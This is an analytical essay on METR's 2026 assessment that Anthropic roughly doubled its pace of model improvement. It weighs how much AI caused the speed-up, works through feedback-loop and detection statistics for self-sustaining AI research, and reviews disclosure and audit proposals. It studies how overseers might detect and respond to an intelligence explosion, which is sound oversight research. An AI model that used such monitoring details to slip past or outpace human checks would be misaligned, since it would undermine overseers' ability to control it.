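Public benchmarks and staff surveys leave out most of what a laboratory knows about its own progress. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of that internal evidence, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

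### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's list of the evidence it examined, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes separate measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

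METR received benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them. An outsider who watches only public releases would plot such models late or not at all. METR did not try the models itself or ask to, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are especially important because capability scores alone can't show whether gains came from better algorithms or more chips. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed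 that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Even full publication might have left room for disagreement, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety research. None of this clearly biases the estimate in either direction, and Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

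### The benchmark estimate

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that much of this range comes from assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

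Those assumptions can determine whether the same scores show acceleration. Suppose three successive models solve 50, 70 and 90 per cent of a benchmark's tasks. If the tasks range evenly from easy to hard, both steps represent the same gain in capability. If difficulty follows a bell curve, very hard tasks are rare, so the second step requires a gain 44 per cent larger than the first, which indicates acceleration. The assumptions matter most near the top of the scale, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

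When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Catching up with rivals could also explain part of the acceleration. In Epoch's public data, the record score rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, with no second break in the trend. A developer that starts seven points behind the record and catches up within a year gains 22 points, almost 1.5 times the general pace, even though the frontier moves no faster. Anthropic trailed on the index before it took the lead in 2026. Brinsa adds that a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

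### A jump that also fits

An unusually good model can be mistaken for a faster trend. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 5 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to that year's models will rise about 22.5 points a year, 1.5 times the true rate.

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), forum user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, and the newest unreleased models are evidence for METR's view. According to Mowshowitz, they raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos also fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one.

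| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay before the new slope | 1.69 |

The ten-week delay allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and the time their work takes to reach the next one. dprkay thinks the real delay may be longer, especially for improvements in pretraining. With a longer delay, AI could have caused the acceleration in these data only if its effect on research began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5.

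The replotted charts give another reason not to extend any of these lines. The Opus models alone gain almost 35 points a year, and the larger Mythos models gain 27 to 29. At these rates, the two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the rates can't last. The Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on output from Mythos.

dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that rate. A slope that keeps getting steeper would be better evidence of feedback than one that changed once, but the error bars are wide enough for a single straight line too.

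### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A rough calculation from public figures supports this. METR's newer trend rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If AECI points are about the same size as Epoch's, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points. For compute alone to produce the extra 14 points, it would have had to grow about 28-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's total spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with spending growing fourfold a year. Falling chip prices could not plausibly turn that into 28-fold growth in training compute.

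METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted from the quotation. Davidson points to reinforcement learning.

METR judges that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. The estimate is subjective and substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The published interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that they now test far more ideas. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to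 the most important parts of training, though researchers reported early "signs of life".

More experiments need more chips, which complicates the figure of 80 per cent. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power for research probably did grow faster. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company that wants the most progress for its money should also give them about K times as much computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

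software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

When labour and chips grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and chips for 45 per cent. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80 to 44 per cent, with chips accounting for 36 per cent and other causes for the remaining 20 per cent.

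Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives and does not measure how fast its research compute grew. Extra chips may also have become more expensive as the company took them from training or from customers. He calculates, though, that AI's share returns to 80 per cent only if the cost of additional computing power rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. One of METR's interviewees supports his argument, describing researchers as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

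The two figures partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more research chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also caused the acceleration that came from those chips. But self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration with chips held fixed, so 44 per cent is the more relevant figure for judging that, if Tadepalli is right about what Anthropic did.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

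Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

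In August, Anthropic said in its second Risk Report, which covers February to July, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the report, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

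The private version of the report, which METR also read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right given this uncertainty.

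METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

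Her reading is reasonable, because the threshold requires only that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling, and that AI be a plausible cause. A stricter reader could still object that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall capabilities, and that METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, is well short of two. Such a reader could also object that if progress has exactly doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only 1.8 times as fast, or 1.44 times using Tadepalli's 44 per cent.

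The choice of baseline could change the answer in either direction. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping in 2025, the rate before AI was lower than this baseline and the true acceleration is larger. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch of faster progress, the threshold is higher than twice METR's baseline.

### From doubled progress to faster researchers

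If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of several inputs. Cotra calculates the researcher speedup that this doubling would require.

Cotra starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, their growth rates add. Suppose both used to triple every year, so each contributed 1.10 (the natural log of 3) to a total of 2.20. If the total doubles to 4.40 while training compute still contributes 1.10, algorithms must contribute 3.30, three times as much as before. If algorithmic efficiency used to grow tenfold a year instead, the same calculation gives about 2.5 times. Cotra uses roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

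Next, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a Cobb–Douglas function that gives each an exponent of one half. If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or 4- to 9-fold.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent on labour. The table gives the labour uplift that different exponents would require.

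| Exponent on labour | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Tadepalli's model) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.2 (0.33, with duplicated work) | 32 | 98 | 243 |

The last row uses the assumptions under which a fourfold labour uplift made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. An uplift of 98 is hard to believe, so if AI caused most of a real doubling, either labour matters more than those assumptions imply or research compute also grew faster. If Tadepalli is right and both grew together, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes only three times as much labour and research compute, rather than a ninefold labour uplift.

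In her final step, Cotra accounts for her earlier point that the labour uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Because progress has already been faster for several months, she estimates that the uplift might need to be about tenfold today.

How quickly the required uplift grows depends on the returns to research. If returns match the earlier central estimate of one, and efficiency and research effort both tripled every year before the acceleration, then keeping algorithms improving at twice their old pace would require effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. AI would have to supply the extra threefold growth through labour alone. With a labour exponent of one half, the labour uplift would have to grow ninefold a year, so an uplift of 4 at the start would have to reach 12 after six months. At three times the old pace, it would have to rise from 9 to 81 over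 the same six months. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore plausible near the bottom of her range, but looks low near the top unless returns to research are higher.

She notes that it matches surprisingly well the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The match adds little support, since the staff figure comes from informal emoji polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the uplift from coding agents is above two in all the models that Kwa (2026) considers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, an uplift of just over two would not double overall progress in any row of the table.

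### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining one

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. He divides the feedback loop into three links and examines what the findings imply for each.

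His largest update is about the link from capability to research labour, which he now thinks is much stronger than he previously believed. A moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in the amount of useful research AI can do.

How much extra labour adds to total research effort depends on whether it is useful without extra experiments. Davidson argues that progress has roughly doubled through labour alone, which rules out the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck. A bottleneck could still appear later, and some algorithmic advances may depend on ever larger training runs. Tadepalli's objection is most damaging to this step of the argument, because if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, the past year has not tested what labour can do alone, and the strong bottleneck view is not ruled out.

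He updates only slightly on the last link, from research effort back to capability, because his argument for higher returns to research applies only to the part of the speed-up that AI did not cause.

A simple calculation shows how a lasting doubling could occur with a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that people and chips, growing at their old rates, would produce progress at a pace v₀, and that every unit of progress leads to R further units through AI's help with research. R is the reproduction number from the growth models. Once the pace v has settled,

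v = v₀ + R · v, so v = v₀/(1 − R)

A doubled pace corresponds to R = 0.5, halfway to the threshold of 1. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the increase, R is about 0.44, and if it caused 44 per cent, Tadepalli's figure, R is about 0.31. A tripled pace would give R = 0.67, still below the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the pace has settled, which may be wrong. If R is above one, the pace never settles and keeps rising past twice its old level. After a single year, an R of 0.5 and an R just above one could both produce METR's 1.9. If AI instead gave researchers a one-time boost that is already wearing off, R is lower than the calculation suggests.

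The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, draws a stronger conclusion from the evidence than Davidson does. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

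Three pieces of evidence support a large update. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a close observer, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and that forecast was too low. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, although Anthropic redacted the details. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the share of research led by AI and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027.

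But the Project's two forecasts put only months between AI that can replace the best AI researchers and AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. A gap of months probably requires more than that, with R rising from around one half to above one by some time in 2027. R could rise that much if each new model helps researchers more than the last, but METR's published series is too short to show whether this is happening.

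## How early a crossing could be detected, and at what rate of false alarms

METR's published series from Anthropic will gain only a few readings a year. After each one, an analyst has to decide whether to raise an alarm or wait. Repeating this decision changes the error rates.

### Deciding after every reading

An analyst who tests a steady series every quarter for five years, each time using all the data so far and a 5 per cent limit on false positives, has about a 25 per cent chance of at least one false positive. That is five times the intended rate, though lower than for twenty unrelated indicators, because successive tests share most of their data.

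Sequential methods control how often false alarms occur over the whole period of monitoring. E. S. Page described a widely used one in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), which dealt with checking factory output. It is a version of the CUSUM test that never lets the running total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the latest quarter's growth minus normal growth, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the rise the analyst wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h. If k is 0.5 and six quarterly readings are 0.2, −0.6, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.1, then S is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6 and 3.2. If h is 3, the alarm goes off in the sixth quarter.

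The table shows what different thresholds achieve when growth rises by one standard deviation and k is 0.5.

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of one within five years | Average delay in detecting a real rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 40% | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 29 years | 16% | 1.6 years |
| 4 | 84 years | 6% | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 230 years | 2% | 2.6 years |

Waiting another half a year makes false alarms almost three times as rare. But a rise of one standard deviation may be large. If quarterly growth in the ECI averages just under 4 points with a standard deviation of 2, such a rise would take annual growth from about 15 points to 23. A rise half that size would take nearly seven years on average to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 4.

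Better measurement helps more than a lower threshold. A laboratory with an internal measure half as noisy could detect the original rise in about eight months instead of 2.1 years, without more false alarms. All these figures assume that the analyst knows the normal growth rate and its variability, and nobody knows either very well for AI.

### How soon a weak loop becomes visible

The table above also assumes that growth jumps to a new level. Feedback that has only just become self-sustaining starts far more gently. Burtsev's formula, explained with the growth models, gives the speed at which a small extra gain in capability grows. With damping (vσ) of 1 a year, a reproduction number (R) of 1.2 and a half-year development cycle, the rate is

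1 × 0.2 / (1 + 1 × 1.2 × 0.5) = 0.125

or about 12.5 per cent a year, so the gain takes some 5.5 years to double.

The next table shows results for different inputs, calculated with the full equation because the short formula is accurate only near the threshold. The last column matters for detection because an extra gain of 1.5 ECI points would have to grow about fourfold before it stood out from the scatter in Epoch AI's data.

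| R | Damping, per year | Development cycle | Extra gain doubles in | Grows fourfold in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 | 6 months | 21 years | 42 years |
| 1.2 | 1 | 6 months | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 1 | 3 months | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 1.2 | 3 | 6 months | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1 | 6 months | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 3 | 3 months | 6 months | 13 months |

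The signal comes quickly only when R is well above one. When R is 1.2, it takes 5.5 years, and halving the development cycle shortens that by only a year.

R probably wouldn't stay at 1.2 for eleven years, though. If it started at one and rose by 0.5 a year, with a half-year cycle and damping of 1, an extra gain would grow by only about 15 per cent in the first year, but it would double in a bit over two years and quadruple in a bit over three. The delay therefore depends mostly on how fast R rises after the crossing, which an analyst can't know in advance from capability trends alone.

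Estimating R directly avoids the wait. Burtsev expects that changes in how effectively each gain in research capability produces the next may be detectable before the most visible acceleration. If a laboratory could measure each of the three quantities that make up R to within about 20 per cent, with independent errors, its estimate of R would have an error of about 35 per cent. An estimate of 1.2 would then imply a roughly 70 per cent chance that R is above one. For 95 per cent confidence, the estimate would have to reach about 1.8, and at that value an extra gain already doubles every 19 months.

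Still, a laboratory could track R as it approaches the threshold. Estimates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in successive years would be a useful warning. They would be more useful if the same method produced all three, because a constant error would distort the level more than the trend. Capability charts offer no comparable warning before the crossing.

### How much an alarm should change anyone's mind

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how likely feedback was beforehand and on the test's error rates. Suppose AI progress has become self-sustaining in 100 of 1,000 similar situations. A test with 80 per cent sensitivity raises the alarm in 80 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, it also raises the alarm in 45 of the other 900, so 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64 per cent, are correct. If the false-positive rate is 30 per cent, it raises 270 false alarms, and 23 per cent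 of all alarms are correct.

| Chance of feedback before the test | After an alarm, 5% false-positive rate | After an alarm, 30% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 23% |
| 30% | 87% | 53% |
| 50% | 94% | 73% |

A false-positive rate of 30 per cent is not too pessimistic, because the standard test for explosive growth gave false alarms about 70 per cent of the time on simulated prices whose volatility had risen. With a 70 per cent false-positive rate, an alarm would raise the probability of feedback from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent.

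The absence of an alarm can also be weak evidence against feedback. With 80 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it lowers the chance of feedback from 10 to about 2 per cent. But the same test detected only 13 per cent of short explosive phases in simulations with 100 observations and a strong drift, and at that sensitivity the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only from 10 to about 9 per cent.

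Combining several indicators can improve on these figures if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two tests each have 80 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, alarms from both raise a 10 per cent chance of feedback to 97 per cent. But if both use scores from the same coding benchmarks, their errors may overlap. If the second test repeats 80 per cent of the first's false alarms and 95 per cent of its correct ones, two alarms imply a 68 per cent chance of feedback, barely more than the 64 per cent from one.

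The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends following several imperfect indicators in real time: time horizons, scores on privately held benchmarks, and researchers' own views of how much AI helps them. The first two could easily share a bias towards tasks with checkable answers. Researchers' views have a different weakness, since people tend to overestimate the help they get. Those views therefore add more independent evidence than another benchmark would, though less than an experiment would.

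### Warning signs from tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for general signs that a system is close to an abrupt change, such as a clear lake turning murky. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) argued that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, and the measurements as a whole vary more widely. In the simple autoregression from the section on statistical tests, raising the coefficient ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large.

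In Burtsev's model, too, an extra gain fades more slowly as R approaches the threshold. With damping of 1 a year and a half-year cycle, the gain takes about 1.8 years to lose half its size when R is 0.5, and about ten years when R is 0.9. At the threshold it doesn't fade at all. In theory, then, recovery should slow before acceleration becomes self-sustaining.

Analysts very probably could not observe this in AI research. They would need to follow a disturbance for years while R hardly changed, and to know how capability would have developed without the disturbance. Rising variance is no easier to use. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break had 17 record-setting models. An estimate of ρ from that many models has a standard error of about 0.2, so values of 0.5 and 0.9 are barely distinguishable. The variance can also rise because benchmarks become noisier as models approach full marks.

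A laboratory might learn more from an accidental disturbance, for example by recording how long its research takes to catch up after an outage of its AI tools. But an outage of a few days would probably have too small an effect to detect.

The record of these signals in other fields is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they selected only the runs that collapsed, common warning statistics gave an elevated rate of false positives, probably because a chance collapse requires a series of shocks in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery. Researchers who study only historical collapses can therefore find warning signs that had no predictive value. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection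 of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, they found that error rates could be severe even under favourable assumptions.

The same bias could affect any search for precursors in the history of technology. Someone who had studied only the fields where progress took off would also need to check how often the same signs appeared in fields where it didn't.

### Withholding a new model from some teams

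Experiments can measure whether better AI speeds up research without waiting for a trend to change. Cunningham and colleagues suggested randomly assigning researchers to a newer or an older model. A laboratory could withhold the new model from randomly chosen teams for several months, or give it to everyone in stages, in random order.

Withholding the new model from half the teams for 26 weeks gives a longer comparison than releasing it to four groups at three-week intervals, but the company loses more research. If the model makes teams 1.5 times as productive, a team without it loses a third of the output it could have had. The company would then lose the equivalent of about 4.3 weeks of research by withholding the model, or about 1.5 weeks by staggering its release. However, the staggered comparison ends after nine weeks, when many researchers may still be learning to use the model, so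 it could understate the lasting benefit.

The old and new models also have to differ enough in capability for their effects on productivity to be measured. Suppose that after adjusting for each team's past record, output still varies by 25 per cent between teams with the same model. A laboratory wants to know whether each ECI point raises productivity by 15 per cent, the central threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, or by only 5 per cent. If the models are three points apart, those gains compound to 52 and 16 per cent. The laboratory then needs about 13 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of telling the two rates apart, compared with nearly 120 if the models are one point apart.

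Both designs need each team's computing budget to be fixed. If the laboratory gave more chips to the teams that AI had made more productive, as Tadepalli would expect, the result would mix the effect of the model with that of the extra chips. Shared code can also hide part of the gain. If teams without the new model still got a third of its benefit through their colleagues' improvements, a true gain of 50 per cent would be measured as 29 per cent.

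Even a perfect trial of this kind covers only the first half of the loop. To check whether the extra research improves the next model, the laboratory could train small models with and without the improvements that AI contributed and compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same score. This comparison would miss improvements that work only at large scale.

A company that already planned to wait before using a new model for its own research could run such trials with little extra effort. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) discusses how outsiders could verify such a delay. If a company adopted one for safety reasons, it could end the delay a few weeks early for randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest.

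### What laboratories could disclose

Most of the data for these estimates and experiments exists only inside the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper from September 2026 whose long list of contributors includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that governments should consider requiring standard reports to regulators and outside auditors. The reports could cover

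- the likelihood of an explosion, including how spending divides between people, experiments and AI researchers, and how far computing power, data or slow training runs limit progress
- its onset, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency
- human oversight, including how companies decide to widen internal use of AI, where it affects important research decisions, and what incidents occur

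The paper also suggests that independent testers evaluate models before companies use them internally, and that auditors work inside some companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Testing models before internal use would remove much of the detection delay caused by waiting for public releases.

The two onset measures complement each other because one tracks the use of AI and the other tracks the results. But the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet defined the onset precisely, and a regulator can't set an alarm threshold or calculate its error rates without a definition. The list also leaves out how much laboratories benefit from one another's improvements. A regulator with reports from all of them could estimate this better than any single company, and could then look for a crossing by the industry as a whole.

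The British government has taken a softer approach. AISI's November primer discusses what developers could do, and what evidence would help governments and the public track automated research. It warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Yet AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers, so companies could withhold the figures that matter most.

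In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make such disclosure compulsory, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours publication but accepts that some sensitive information may be suitable only for the American government. That seems a reasonable compromise, since details of algorithmic progress could help competitors to accelerate. Another safeguard worth copying is in METR's agreement with Anthropic, which allowed METR to say that the company had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

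Anthropic has started publishing some figures voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to the September policy paper, the share of Anthropic's research that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

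That share could easily serve as an alarm. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reassess their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. If Anthropic's share followed an S-curve through its two readings, it would have passed 50 per cent about six weeks after the second. If it followed a straight line, it would reach that level in January 2027. The trigger could therefore come very early, but it measures automation rather than acceleration, and even complete automation might leave R below one. Passing 50 per cent would be a good reason to examine the other evidence more closely, but not to conclude that the loop sustains itself.

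Computing power is easier to audit than research contributions. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job they run on their chips, with its purpose, and publish audited totals. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown depended on it, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to detect the share of a research budget used to run AI researchers rising from a tenth to half, the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration in one of Cunningham and colleagues' estimates.

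### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Suppose that acting on a false alarm costs C, and that acting in time on a true one prevents a loss of L. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, acting is worthwhile when

p · L > (1 − p) · C

L must exceed about 0.6 times C if p is 64 per cent, and 3.4 times C if p is 23 per cent. Even the noisier alarm can therefore justify a demand for data or an extra audit, since both cost little. A long halt to development would be justified only if it prevented a much larger loss or the evidence were better.

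Under its central assumptions, the September paper calculates that the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about 1.5 years after full automation. On the same assumptions, the pace would double after about nine and a half months and reach ten times its starting level seven or eight months later. Regulators who waited for a doubling could lose six of those seven or eight months if they received figures quarterly and a quarter late. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that annual assessments would be too slow. But the September paper's calculation starts from full automation and ignores shortages of computing power and data, so it describes a fast case.

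False alarms do harm beyond slowing research. People may ignore the next alarm, and cautious companies may fall behind rivals that ignored this one. The September paper mentions delays to AI's benefits and the danger that a government could use its powers to slow every company except a favoured one. It still argues for preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence arrives, because it may be too late to act once an explosion begins.

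In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tries to limit the harm from being wrong. It favours measures that address serious and irreversible harms, hardly slow the spread of existing AI, have benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse. Disclosure meets these conditions fairly well, but a compulsory pause would fail at least the third, because it would bring no benefit if the danger never appeared.

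As an intermediate response to an alarm, a laboratory could briefly withhold its newest model from a random half of its research teams. If the alarm was false, the laboratory would lose a few weeks of research at most. If it was true, the restriction would slow the feedback loop somewhat, and the difference in progress between the two groups would show how much the model had been speeding up research.
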